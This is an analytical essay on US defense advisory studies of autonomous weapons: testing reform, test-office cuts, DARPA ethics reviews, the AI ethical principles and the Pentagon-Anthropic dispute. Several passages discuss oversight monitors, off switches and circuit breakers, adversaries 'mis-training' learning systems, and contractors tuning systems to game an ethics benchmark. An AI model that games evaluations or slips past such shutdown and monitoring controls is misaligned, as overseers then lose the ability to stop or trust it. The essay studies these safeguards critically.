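In November 2014 the under secretary for acquisition asked the Defense Science Board what was preventing "greater operational use of autonomy". The resulting *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), led by Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, found both benefits and "potential perils", but urged the Pentagon to act immediately because the technology was widely for sale. It cited a $400 drone on the Chinese shopping site Alibaba, with autonomous flight control and an advertised payload of one kilogram.

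This study was a clearer warning than the first. It had a chapter on trust and treated both too much and too little trust as dangers. A machine may sense its surroundings differently from its human teammates, fail to detect that it has left the conditions it was built for, or be unable to explain what it did. Warehouse robots can have these problems too, but military machines may also face an enemy who is trying to deceive them.

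The board called the Pentagon's methods "inadequate for testing software that learns and adapts". Such software may give a different and better answer next month, so testers cannot check it against a fixed answer, and they can never test it completely. An enemy might also "mis-train" it by exposing it to misleading situations.

The board told the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation and the developmental test office to devise a new approach to testing. Testing would start early and continue for as long as the system was in use. Testers would run thousands of simulated cases, then hold live trials at the extremes to see whether the real system behaved like the simulated one. Independent "red teams" would look for weaknesses at every stage.

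The board suggested trying the approach on logistics software first. An experienced supply officer can easily judge whether a delivery plan is good. An attack is harder to judge, especially if the correct decision was to hold fire and nobody can be certain who was in the building.

It also proposed fitting some systems with a second processor, which could simulate a command before the machine carried it out, block the command if the result would break the rules, and record the machine's decisions for investigators. Like Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, the processor would offer little protection when the machine had misidentified the target. The recordings would still be valuable, given the conflicting accounts of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

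Some of the board's ideas fit poorly with its concern about testing. In one diagram, the board showed how an operator who supervises a system without approving each action could let it act outside its "designed constraints" to take advantage of new opportunities. Testers are least likely to have tried the system under those conditions.

The board also wanted every autonomous program to have a communications plan, drawing on the Army's experience of explaining the destruction of chemical weapons to the public. It feared that opposition to lethal weapons could spread to harmless uses of autonomy. That fear was reasonable for supply software, but a communications plan can't replace evidence that a weapon works. Critics of military ethics research had worried about this kind of reassurance.

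In its 2016 study, the board wrote that researchers still had to work out the best ways to test for emergent behavior in groups of machines. The 2012 directive had by then required such testing for more than three years, although nobody fully knew how to do it.

### What became of the advice

The 2012 study's clearest influence was on research. The Pentagon's laboratories coordinated their work through an Autonomy Community of Interest, a working group led by Jon Bornstein. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein 2015), which presented the group's plans to industry, begins with the board's report and its definition of autonomy. The task force had asked for more research on four subjects in particular: cooperation between people and machines, perception, large teams of manned and unmanned systems, and testing. The four main areas of the group's portfolio matched those subjects one for one.

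This does well on the four tests. The report came first, the group's leader cited it, and the match is much more specific than a shared interest in safety. A rival explanation is that the laboratories may have used the report partly to justify work they wanted to do anyway, since they were already working on these subjects and had briefed the task force on some of them. Even so, the board probably had some influence on the decision to give testing its own place in the portfolio.

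The case that the task force influenced the directive is weaker, though stronger than the publication date suggests. The task force finished gathering information in October 2011, so officials could have heard its main findings a year before Carter signed the directive. The task force had also asked the under secretary for acquisition to establish research on testing autonomous systems, and the directive later gave the same official a very similar job.

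But that official was the obvious person for the job, and there is no record that Carter or the drafters used the report. The directive also did not follow all of the report's advice. It relied on regression testing, although the task force had warned that agencies used to this method would struggle with software that does not always respond the same way.

It is harder to find evidence that the studies changed how testers worked. The board's later studies are a rough guide to whether its earlier advice was followed. In 2012 it asked for new test methods, and in 2016 it called the existing methods inadequate. Its *Test and Evaluation* (2024) responded to a request to look for ways to make testing faster and more efficient. The Pentagon may have made progress between these studies, but it evidently had not solved the problem.

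In December 2024 the Pentagon issued DoD Manual 5000.101, on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual is consistent with the board's advice to use special methods for such systems, but it came more than eight years after the second study. By then machine learning was so common in military software that the Pentagon would have needed a manual even if the board had never mentioned the subject.

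In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, compared the Pentagon's test policies with leading practices. GAO was not evaluating the board, but one of these practices, involving testers early, was among the board's main recommendations in 2016. GAO found the practices "largely not reflected" in the policies for the two kinds of program that account for most weapons spending. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, quoted this finding in an August 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). They added that the Pentagon had not addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations. If GAO, which reports to Congress, has this much trouble getting its recommendations adopted, an advisory board with no power over budgets is unlikely to do better.

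### Cuts to the test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an antiaircraft gun, the Sergeant York, failed its tests. The office watches weapons trials, most of them run by others, and reports whether the weapons work. In 2016 the Defense Science Board gave this office a leading role in finding new ways to test software that learns.

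On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational testing office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), the office had 94 staff, 82 of them civilians. The order left 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

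The cut looks larger in GAO's figures, which Warren and Norcross quote. GAO counted a drop from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and the most likely reason for the difference is that many of the 126 were vacant. The two Democrats say the office's budget was cut by almost 80%. The order also ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research center that managed the office's test data, and staff told GAO that they could not access the central data for about two months.

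The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 to 173. The office still had almost six programs per civilian position, up from about two. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, by the watchdog group POGO, counts 99 programs that lost oversight, including the Army's new rifle. This count may be higher than the net drop of 92 because the office added a few programs while removing others. These figures cover all kinds of weapons, so they do not show how many autonomous weapons programs were affected.

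Hegseth's complaint about speed had some basis. The board had called the Pentagon's testing process "rigid" in 2016, and it thought the strict separation of developmental and operational testing hindered modern software development. In the summary of *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), GAO acknowledged that the reorganization had streamlined some processes. But the board wanted testers to stay with a system from its first prototype until its retirement, which takes more of their time, and GAO found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise for some programs.

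Several former senior defense officials worried more about independence than about workload. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, they said the cuts might speed up fielding but could remove a critical check. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that faulty weapons will eventually cost far more than the office did. Nobody can confirm that prediction yet, though rebuilding one large program could easily wipe out a year's savings. The Pentagon's own case is also weak, since according to Warren and Norcross, the department had given no analysis to justify the reorganization by May 2026.

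The greatest risk for autonomous weapons may come from programs the office does not oversee. The services can develop some weapons through a faster route called the "middle tier of acquisition", meant for rapid prototyping and fielding. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of these programs, and in February 2026 it was overseeing 15 of about 110. GAO was concerned that the services might be using the faster route to avoid operational testing. In 2012 the board found that autonomous systems were not getting those tests because of two wars, and a service may now be able to skip them in peacetime.

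The public has also lost its best source of test results. By July 31, 2026, the office had removed all of its unclassified annual reports from its website, as Terrill (2026) also reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*. Warren and Norcross argue that Congress always intended the public to have the reports, but the passage of law they quote requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version, which is not quite the same as posting it online. Without the reports, outsiders will find it much harder to learn whether testers found a fault in an autonomous weapon and whether anyone fixed it before troops received the weapon.

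## DARPA's ethics advice and assurance research

DARPA funds prototypes years before the Pentagon's testers see a finished weapon, so it can respond to a warning while the design is still easy to change. In 2010 the agency asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, how officials should think about ethical, legal and societal issues in military research. The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering published the resulting report, *Emerging and Readily Available Technologies and National Security*, in 2014.

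The study covered robots, cyber weapons, nonlethal weapons and human enhancement. Its committee assumed that national defense was a morally sound goal and that people in military research wanted to behave ethically. The study was therefore mainly a guide for program managers who already wanted to consider ethics, and was less of a check on those who were reluctant.

### Questions for program managers

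The committee listed dozens of questions, sorted mostly by whom a technology might affect, from soldiers to enemies and future generations. Several apply directly to autonomous weapons:

- Would the technology "cede control of combat capabilities to nonhuman systems to an unacceptable degree"?
- If it moves decisions to lower ranks, who is accountable for them, and will people at those ranks be less likely to question its use?
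- Would the United States consider it unethical for an enemy to use the same technology against Americans?
- Could an enemy respond with something ethically worse than the weapon itself?
- Would American restraint persuade other countries to hold back?

Asking such questions can reveal practical problems, but the committee set no thresholds, so "unacceptable degree" is as open to interpretation as the 2012 directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment".

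The committee also proposed that researchers name likely ethical problems in their funding proposals and that someone at the agency screen every project, including classified ones. Most projects would need no further review. For the rest, the agency could change the project, slow it down, pay for research on the problem, or drop the project. Because early predictions would often be wrong, the agency would recheck all its projects from time to time.

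The National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering expected that screening would rarely need even one full-time employee. They wanted the procedure to have a "light footprint" and warned that such policies can turn into checklists. They also wanted agencies to make someone accountable for ethical issues. As a comparison, they described companies whose quality engineers report both to their project and to a separate manager, who can support them if they object to the project's methods. The Army's evaluators of Patriot training had no such backing. The committee let each agency choose its own arrangement.

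### Ten years to a regular review

DARPA was slow to adopt anything like this procedure. Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, who managed a program on urban surveillance, told Defense One that bringing in ethicists at the start was a new approach, and that previously a program might have considered ethics at the end (*Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project*, 2019). He may have been speaking only for his part of the agency, since DARPA also had outside advisers on Safe Genes, a gene-editing program that started in 2017.

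In 2023 DARPA was still asking the public how to assess the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of new technology. The Institute for Progress (2023), a Washington think tank, suggested using probabilistic forecasts to estimate the risk of misuse.

The following year DARPA brought in Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, as its first ELSI visiting scholar. She created a review for every program the agency starts, about 50 a year according to DARPA's *Introducing ELSI* (2024). She described the process in an interview, *Rebecca Crootof on AI, DARPA, and the ELSI Framework* (Frazier, Crootof and Patja, 2024). While a program is still taking shape, its team meets an adviser, ideally an outside expert. They assume that the technology works and discuss who would use it, whom it could harm, how enemies might counter it and what training it would require. The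 adviser then helps write recommendations.

Crootof said it would be a failure if people filled in the worksheet and thought they had finished. That concern, the screening of every program and the use of outside experts all closely match the 2014 study's advice. DARPA had commissioned the study, so at least some of its leaders must have known that advice. But Crootof did not mention the study in the interview, and she had learned the term ELSI only shortly before applying for the job. Civilian science, especially genetics, had used similar reviews for decades, and DARPA could have copied those. The ten-year delay also suggests something else prompted the review. In July 2024 DARPA's director, Stefanie Tompkins, was still "trying to flesh out" the approach, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI*.

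### A checkpoint in the air

Root's program, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy (URSA), would send drones and ground robots ahead of a patrol to look for threats among civilians. Daniels and Williams, who worked on its legal and ethical analysis at the Institute for Defense Analyses, wrote in *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (2020) that it was "not a weapons system". But its information could influence whom soldiers shot.

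In FCW's *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (2019), Root compared URSA to a traffic checkpoint. If a van approaches at 55 miles per hour, soldiers may have 15 seconds to decide whether it is carrying explosives or children. They put out a stop sign, then perhaps fire a flare or warning shots, and learn from each response. Similarly, a drone would warn a person on the street, watch the response and perhaps try again. It would send video and location data to a human, who would judge whether the person was dangerous. The software would act more independently when suspicion was low and give a human more control as suspicion rose.

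That human would have to be very careful, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose one person in 1,000 is hostile, and 80% of hostile people ignore a warning, compared with 10% of everyone else. A person who ignores one warning then has a 0.8% chance of being hostile. If the responses are independent, the chance rises to 6% after two ignored warnings and 34% after three, so even then the person is probably harmless.

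The responses may not be independent, however, since a deaf person will not respond to any spoken warning. If the people who ignore the first warning always ignore the others, the chance stays at 0.8% however many times the drone repeats the warning. Root's partial answer was to try a different signal, such as a laser pointed at the ground. But he was inconsistent about what the responses would mean. He said that after noncombatants had been given every opportunity to leave, anyone left "would then have hostile intent", but soon added that people might have good reasons to stay.

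Root also worried that the drones might frighten or anger innocent people. He admitted that URSA could end up "terrorizing the population" and was not convinced it would work.

### Did the advisers change URSA?

URSA's panel of lawyers, philosophers and other academics first met before DARPA had hired any contractors. It then met quarterly and gave written technical guidance. One adviser, Paul Scharre, had led the working group behind the 2012 directive. He was more comfortable with machines that present facts than with ones that make judgments. By that standard, URSA could show a soldier that a man had ignored two warnings, but it should not label him hostile.

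Daniels and Williams showed how a legal rule could become an engineering requirement. The law of war requires soldiers to treat people of unknown status as civilians. Software that cannot determine someone's status should therefore check with an operator before doing anything that could cause that person disproportionate harm. Designers then need to work out how long the exchange will take and leave the operator enough time to review the evidence. Daniels and Williams also wanted developers to keep a written record of ethical risks, including research gaps such as the reliability of software that recognizes certain kinds of human behavior in images.

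Daniels and Williams did not report which of these requirements URSA's contractors adopted. The best evidence that advisers changed a design comes from Crootof, who had earlier advised a DARPA program that she did not name. DARPA had planned to compare a track that used the advisers' recommendations with one that did not, but the contractors considered the recommendations "good engineering" and tended to want them, so DARPA abandoned the comparison. The contractor that adopted the most recommendations was the only one to meet all the technical goals and continue to the next phase.

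The program was probably URSA. Kitware, a subcontractor, says that three teams took part in URSA's first phase and that only its own team, led by SoarTech, continued. FCW had listed four contractors sharing $22.6 million, so one may have dropped out or joined another team.

If Crootof's account is right, the advisers changed a design, but the account is weak evidence that their advice made the system better. With three teams, the one that adopted the most advice would have had a one-in-three chance of winning even if the advice made no difference. A well-run team might also be better at both listening to advisers and building robots. The abandoned comparison could have helped separate these explanations, but only a little with so few teams.

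It is also unclear whether URSA reached troops. In April 2023 military police leaders watched a demonstration and considered possible uses, according to Bennett, a colonel in a military police brigade.

### ASIMOV's attempt to measure ethics

Root said in 2019 that URSA's contractors "just want a number" for the potential harm of an action. In 2024 DARPA began Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV), a program to develop numerical measures for military ethics more generally. According to DARPA's *ASIMOV*, researchers are to measure how ethically difficult a situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to handle it.

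In its request for proposals, DARPA asked for a systematic breakdown of ethical values, practical ways to evaluate and quantify them, and a prototype evaluation system. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* likens the intended result to Technology Readiness Levels, a scale from the 1970s that officials still use to rate a technology's maturity. ASIMOV's tools would evaluate a system from outside, whereas Ronald Arkin's ethical governor would have blocked attacks from inside a weapon.

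Measuring difficulty separately is useful because an average score can mislead. Suppose a drone makes the right decision in 99% of easy situations and 60% of hard ones. On a test with 90 easy situations and 10 hard ones, it would score about 95%. In a city where half the situations were hard, it would be right only about 80% of the time. A commander who knew the drone's results at each difficulty level and the difficulty of the mission could predict this drop.

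But someone still has to judge which decision is right. Two experienced commanders might disagree, for instance, about whether to risk the taxi in Arkin's convoy scenario. A benchmark's designers can record the disagreement or pick one answer, but neither settles the moral question. Contractors could also tune their systems to do well on the benchmark without making them behave better elsewhere.

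In December 2024 DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. The companies CoVar and Kitware each have a team, and Saab leads another with MIT. Arizona State University is working with the University of New South Wales, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness* (2025). In May 2025 Duality AI (2025), which makes detailed simulations of real places and machines called "digital twins", said it would work with the CoVar and Kitware teams.

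DARPA planned ASIMOV as a 24-month, two-phase program, so it should be nearing its end. The agency had apparently published no results by early December 2026, and it is too early to apply the four tests. The intended users include the Pentagon's testers, according to ExecutiveGov. The operational test office may have little time to learn a new method after Hegseth's staff cuts.

### Explanations and safeguards

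DARPA also looked for technical answers to the worry that people would trust software they could not understand or check. Its Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, funded ways to make machine-learning systems explain their results. If software identifies a truck as a missile launcher, for example, it might highlight the part of the image that mattered most. An operator who sees that the software relied on a tarpaulin has good reason to doubt the identification. But a Patriot crew may not have time to read an explanation.

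Another program, Assured Autonomy, dealt with the safety of systems that learn. One method in this field pairs a neural network, which is too complicated to check fully, with simpler software that engineers can check. If the network steers a vehicle toward the edge of a permitted area, the simpler software takes over. This works well for limits such as speed or distance, but like Arkin's governor, it cannot protect civilians whom the software fails to recognize.

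DARPA's newer programs address related problems:

- **In the Moment** aims to measure how closely an algorithm's decisions match those of a trusted human. It has its own ethics advisers, as DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) describes.
- **FACT** looks for "useful speed bumps" that would make people think more critically when they talk to a language model. Crootof said that users might abandon the system if these became too annoying.
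- **CODORD**, which DARPA presented to potential bidders in October 2024, concerns AI that can follow a commander's legal and ethical guidance and explain its decisions, according to SpaceWar.

There is no clear public evidence that any of this research reached a fielded weapon. These programs mostly produce methods, and outsiders might not know if a contractor used one in a weapon without announcing it.

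### Better designs or easier approval?

The argument for putting advisers inside a program is that they can change a design before anyone builds it. A rule that software must check with an operator is easy to include at the start, but adding it later may mean replacing the radio, the display and the training. Critics also ask different questions than engineers do, and the National Research Council and National Academy of Engineering thought that critics' objections could reveal technical problems that others had missed. This seems to have happened to URSA's contractors.

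A more skeptical view is that DARPA will readily accept ethical advice that makes a system work better, because the advice then becomes another engineering task, but will find it much harder to accept advice to build something less capable or not to build it. The agency's purpose is to produce breakthroughs, and ASIMOV's request for proposals excluded research that would lead mainly to "evolutionary" improvements. Crootof thought of ethics as an "enabler", and Daniels and Williams recommended early analysis partly because it would help systems pass later reviews such as the directive's.

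The agency also has a reputation to protect. The 2014 committee reminded agencies that ethical problems "definitely are public relations problems", although it considered them much more than that. It cited DARPA's Policy Analysis Market, a plan to predict political events by letting people trade on their outcomes. The project ended after critics objected that it might reward people for committing terrorism.

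The timing is consistent with URSA's advisers having influenced the contractors, since the advisers started first. The path of influence is also fairly well documented, because the advisers gave written guidance and Crootof, if she was describing URSA, saw contractors adopt it. Without a public list of the recommendations and the changes that followed, it is impossible to judge how closely they matched. The main rival explanation is that competent engineers would have made the same changes anyway, and the contractors' remark about "good engineering" gives this some support.

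The public evidence better supports the skeptical view on the larger decision of whether to build a system at all. Crootof did not describe any program that DARPA had stopped or slowed on ethical grounds. But most of her work concerned programs that DARPA had not yet approved, which she was not allowed to discuss, so the agency could have dropped a proposal after her review without any public record of it.

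DARPA has meanwhile continued to test robots that fight. In one recent experiment, four ground robots detected, tracked and engaged simulated threats, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. If that project began after Crootof set up her review, its managers should have discussed before the work started whom the robots could harm.

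## The Defense Innovation Board's AI principles

DARPA's ethics advisers worked on one project at a time, while in 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed five principles for all of the Pentagon's artificial intelligence, from personnel software to weapons. The Secretary of Defense adopted a version of them within four months, and in 2023 the Pentagon reprinted that version in its directive on autonomous weapons. None of the earlier studies is so clearly linked to binding policy. But in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave "responsible AI" a very different meaning and did not mention the principles.

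### How the board wrote them

The Pentagon asked for the principles in July 2018. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) reports that Defense Secretary Jim Mattis made the request after a revolt by workers. That spring, thousands of Google employees had protested against Project Maven, in which the company's software helped analyze drone video, and Google had decided not to renew the contract. The board's chairman, Eric Schmidt, had once run Google. The Pentagon had a practical reason to want principles, because it needed engineers willing to work with it.

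According to the supporting paper for its *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board held expert sessions at Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. It also held public sessions at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, but not at Harvard, because a government shutdown prevented it from giving legal notice. The board heard from more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. Participants included retired generals, an organizer from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, and Rebecca Crootof, who later created DARPA's ethics review. Dario Amodei, then research director at OpenAI, also took part. Seven years later, as head of the AI company Anthropic, he was in a public fight with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons.

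Pentagon officials had many chances to influence the text. A working group from about 25 defense organizations met monthly to help the board. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians "cross-examined" a draft, and the board used their comments to avoid "compromising mission effectiveness". Their involvement probably made the principles easier to adopt, but it also made the board's final text partly a compromise with the people it was advising.

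The Defense Innovation Board did not try to decide when, if ever, an algorithm may choose to kill someone. In its main report, the board wrote that it did not intend to "restrict the Department's capabilities". It recommended that the Pentagon sort its uses of AI by risk and examine the riskier ones more closely, citing the 2014 National Academies study that DARPA had commissioned. That citation is good evidence that one cautionary study influenced another.

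The board proposed these principles:

- **Responsible:** People exercise appropriate levels of judgment and remain responsible for AI systems and their outcomes.
- **Equitable:** The Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people. The board avoided the word "fair" because the military does not want its fights to be fair.
- **Traceable:** Technical experts understand how the systems work and can audit their data and design.
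- **Reliable:** Each system has a well-defined domain of use, and testers check its safety, security and robustness there throughout its life.
- **Governable:** Systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or a machine can shut them down if they misbehave.

### What "governable" asks of a weapon

The supporting paper assumes that AI systems will fail, sometimes in surprising ways. It recommends that designers list the possible failures in advance and build systems that can detect when they are outside the conditions they were made for, and then either ask a person for guidance or stop.

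Suppose a drone designed to attack armored vehicles in open desert drifts over a town and begins to track a school bus. A governable drone would detect that it was outside its domain and abandon the attack or contact its operator. If it did not, the operator or a separate safety mechanism should be able to stop it. Board member Milo Medin, a Google vice president, suggested using simple software with fixed rules to monitor the more complicated AI, according to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019). One such rule could forbid this drone from attacking anything outside a boundary on a map. Medin also suggested physical devices, which the article compares to the gear that stopped early fighter planes from shooting their own propellers.

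Detecting a failure is harder than switching the system off. An off switch would not have helped the Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado in 2003, because the crew did not realize anything was wrong and the software did not detect a fault.

A monitor that detects most failures will also raise false alarms. Suppose the drone makes a dangerous mistake in 1 of 1,000 attacks, and its monitor stops 90% of those mistakes but also 1% of proper attacks. In 10,000 attacks, it would prevent nine of the ten mistakes and interrupt about 100 proper attacks. That may be an excellent trade for nearby civilians, but a commander who sees about 11 needless interruptions for every useful one may want to turn the monitor off.

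The board was also concerned about AI systems that react to an enemy's AI too quickly for people to intervene. It suggested "circuit breakers" for the military, similar to those that halt trading on stock exchanges when prices move past set limits. These could limit the force a system may use or require extra authorization for some operations.

However, the board did not require every system to have an off switch that works at any moment. It explained in a footnote that the military already uses weapons it cannot call back after a certain point, and that a higher standard for AI "could constrain the Department". This argument is reasonable for a missile in its last few seconds of flight, but less convincing for a drone that searches for hours and, unlike an artillery shell, can choose a new target after launch.

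The off switch was also the main issue when the board met to vote on October 31, 2019. The draft called for an ability to "disengage or deactivate" misbehaving systems without specifying who or what would do it. Breaking Defense reported that Danny Hillis, a computer scientist on the board, wanted to include the word "human". The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that Hillis joined by phone, that technical difficulties made the discussion "challenging", and that the agenda allowed half an hour for the principles. The members agreed on "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" and passed the principles unanimously.

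Hillis got the word he wanted, but because of the "or", the principle did not require human control. An automatic cutoff alone would have satisfied it.

### What the Pentagon changed

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the principles in a memorandum dated February 21, 2020. The Pentagon published the new wording three days later in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. The table lists the main differences.

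| Principle | The board's proposal | The adopted version |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" are responsible for development, deployment, use and "outcomes" | "DoD personnel" are responsible for development, deployment and use, and must exercise "care" |
| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the systems | "Relevant personnel" understand them |
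| Reliable | Tests cover safety, security and "robustness" | Tests cover safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown after "escalatory or other" unintended behavior | An ability to shut down systems after "unintended behavior" |

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, attributed most of the changes to lawyers, according to Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020). He said the new text kept the "spirit and intent" of the board's proposal. He also noted that "relevant personnel" covers more people than "technical experts", which could help the operators and commanders who have to rely on a system. The Pentagon also replaced the board's "should" with "will" throughout.

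Neither the board's version of the "governable" principle nor the adopted one required a human to control the off switch, though Navy Times thought that critics might object to the change. The adopted text is close to the draft that Hillis had amended. Shanahan still said there "has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. military adopts new ethics principles for using AI in war* (2020).

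The loss of "outcomes" may matter more. An officer can use a weapon with care and still kill the wrong people. The board's wording kept someone responsible for those deaths, but the adopted version covers only how people develop, deploy and use the system. The Navy-funded ethics report of 2008 had left the same gap. Replacing "robustness" with "effectiveness" also weakened the text, because a weapon can be effective in familiar conditions and fail badly in new ones. The 2023 directive partly fixed this by separately requiring weapons to be robust.

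Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who had taken part in the board's expert sessions, worried that the principles were "a bit of an ethics-washing project". In Fortune's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), she objected that "appropriate" could be interpreted in many ways. The board had defended the word by quoting a 2016 US statement about the 2012 directive that said no single level of human judgment would suit every weapon. That may well be true, but engineers could not use it to determine the right level for a particular weapon.

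### From principles to the directive

The Pentagon then tried to turn the principles into tasks for specific offices. In 2021 it issued a memo on implementing responsible AI, and in 2022 it published a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. The Department of the Air Force describes the Pathway as an outline of how the Pentagon will integrate AI responsibly, guided by ethical principles.

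Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the new directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. Under it, the use of AI in these weapons "will be consistent with the DoD AI Ethical Principles", and the directive includes all five in their 2020 wording. It also requires the under secretary for research and the chief digital and AI officer to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for implementing the principles.

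That order dealt with the principles' biggest weakness, which was that terms like "governable" were too general to test. Testers need a specific requirement, such as that an operator can stop an attack within two seconds of pressing a button. The directive did not set such numbers, so the value of the principles depended on officials writing them later.

The principles also apply only to weapons that use AI. The board had distinguished AI from autonomy because some autonomous systems do not use AI. A weapon that selects targets with conventional software might therefore fall under the rest of the directive but not the principles.

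### Hegseth's memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. His memorandum has a section headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", in which he promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" (Department of War, 2026). He objected to AI models with ideological "tuning" that made their answers less truthful, and to company usage policies that limited lawful military uses. He gave the Pentagon 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into its contracts for AI services.

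Hegseth did not repeal the five principles. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) noted that the strategy left out ethical use without explicitly rescinding the older policy on human control, and warned that commanders might interpret their duties differently. The "any lawful use" language limits what a company can forbid but leaves the Pentagon's own rules in place, so autonomous weapons that needed senior review before the strategy still needed it afterward.

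Other parts of the memorandum put more pressure on the principles. Hegseth told the chief digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his new instructions. Under the 2023 directive, the same office was supposed to turn the principles into testable requirements. He also listed testing and certification among the areas where the Pentagon should eliminate "blockers", and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. Neither the principles nor most of the directive's requirements are set by statute. On a plain reading, the new board could waive some of them, but it is unclear whether it has tried.

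Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", that is, of AI systems not behaving as people intend. This is nearly the opposite of the thinking behind the "governable" principle. He also wanted new commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. That may be sensible for office software, but a weapon might need thousands of new trials after each change of model.

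Reasonable arguments support Hegseth's approach. Troops can die because useful software arrives late, and the Defense Science Board had also complained about slow, rigid testing. But he did not explain how officials should compare the two risks, or whether the answer should differ between a weapon and a program that summarizes documents.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Anthropic later asked how the military was using its model, Claude. Reports had linked Claude to the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro. The question made officials worry that the company might try to block some uses, and the Pentagon asked AI companies to allow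 the use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

Anthropic was reportedly willing to change its usage policy for the Pentagon, except on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Amodei, its chief executive, said such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but he objected that current frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

The Pentagon's argument was mostly about who should decide. Vinh Nguyen, a former National Security Agency official, identifies two questions in the dispute in his part of *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written with Horowitz and published by the Council on Foreign Relations: who controls a deployed system, and what it may lawfully do. A commander who depends on a model during a war needs to know that its maker will not withdraw it. Elected leaders and the officers under them are also accountable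 to the public in a way a company is not. And if the Pentagon accepted one company's limits, others might ask for their own.

Anthropic knew more than most customers could about how its model fails. The Pentagon could reply that the company's limit was unnecessary because the department's directive already required testing and senior review. But the Pentagon can rewrite its directive, and Hegseth had just ordered officials to revise their AI guidance. Anthropic's limit would have mattered most if those safeguards were weakened. Both sides were arguing about a future use, since the Pentagon was not publicly known to have put Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

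On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, bar defense contractors from working with it, and phase out its products within six months. Anthropic sued on March 9. A district court granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26, but an appeals court denied the company's request for a stay on April 8. The Congressional Research Service says that denial undid the injunction.

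The Pentagon's concern about control explains why it would refuse a contract with these limits. It explains the designation much less well, because the Pentagon already had contracts with three competitors and could have used their models instead. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, questioned how the country would benefit from losing a leading AI company's technology. In a June memorandum, the president nevertheless told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly restrict government use.

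Amodei's argument closely resembles the board's "reliable" principle, but this is weak evidence that the board influenced him. In 2019 the board cited a well-known AI safety paper he had co-written in 2016, so if either influenced the other, Amodei probably influenced the board.

### What happened to the two boards

In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board was still advising the incoming administration. *Trump's Pentagon should expand innovation hub, tech panel says* (Albon, 2025) reported that the board wanted more money for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which works with commercial technology companies. On January 29, 2026, 20 days after his AI memorandum, Hegseth approved the board's merger with the Defense Science Board. There is no evidence that the AI principles played a part in the merger.

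The under secretary for research set up the replacement board, which advises the secretary, other senior civilians and the leaders of the Joint Chiefs, according to the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The Department of War announced that the board had 33 appointments by May. Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026) warned that the cuts could hinder the work the board is supposed to help.

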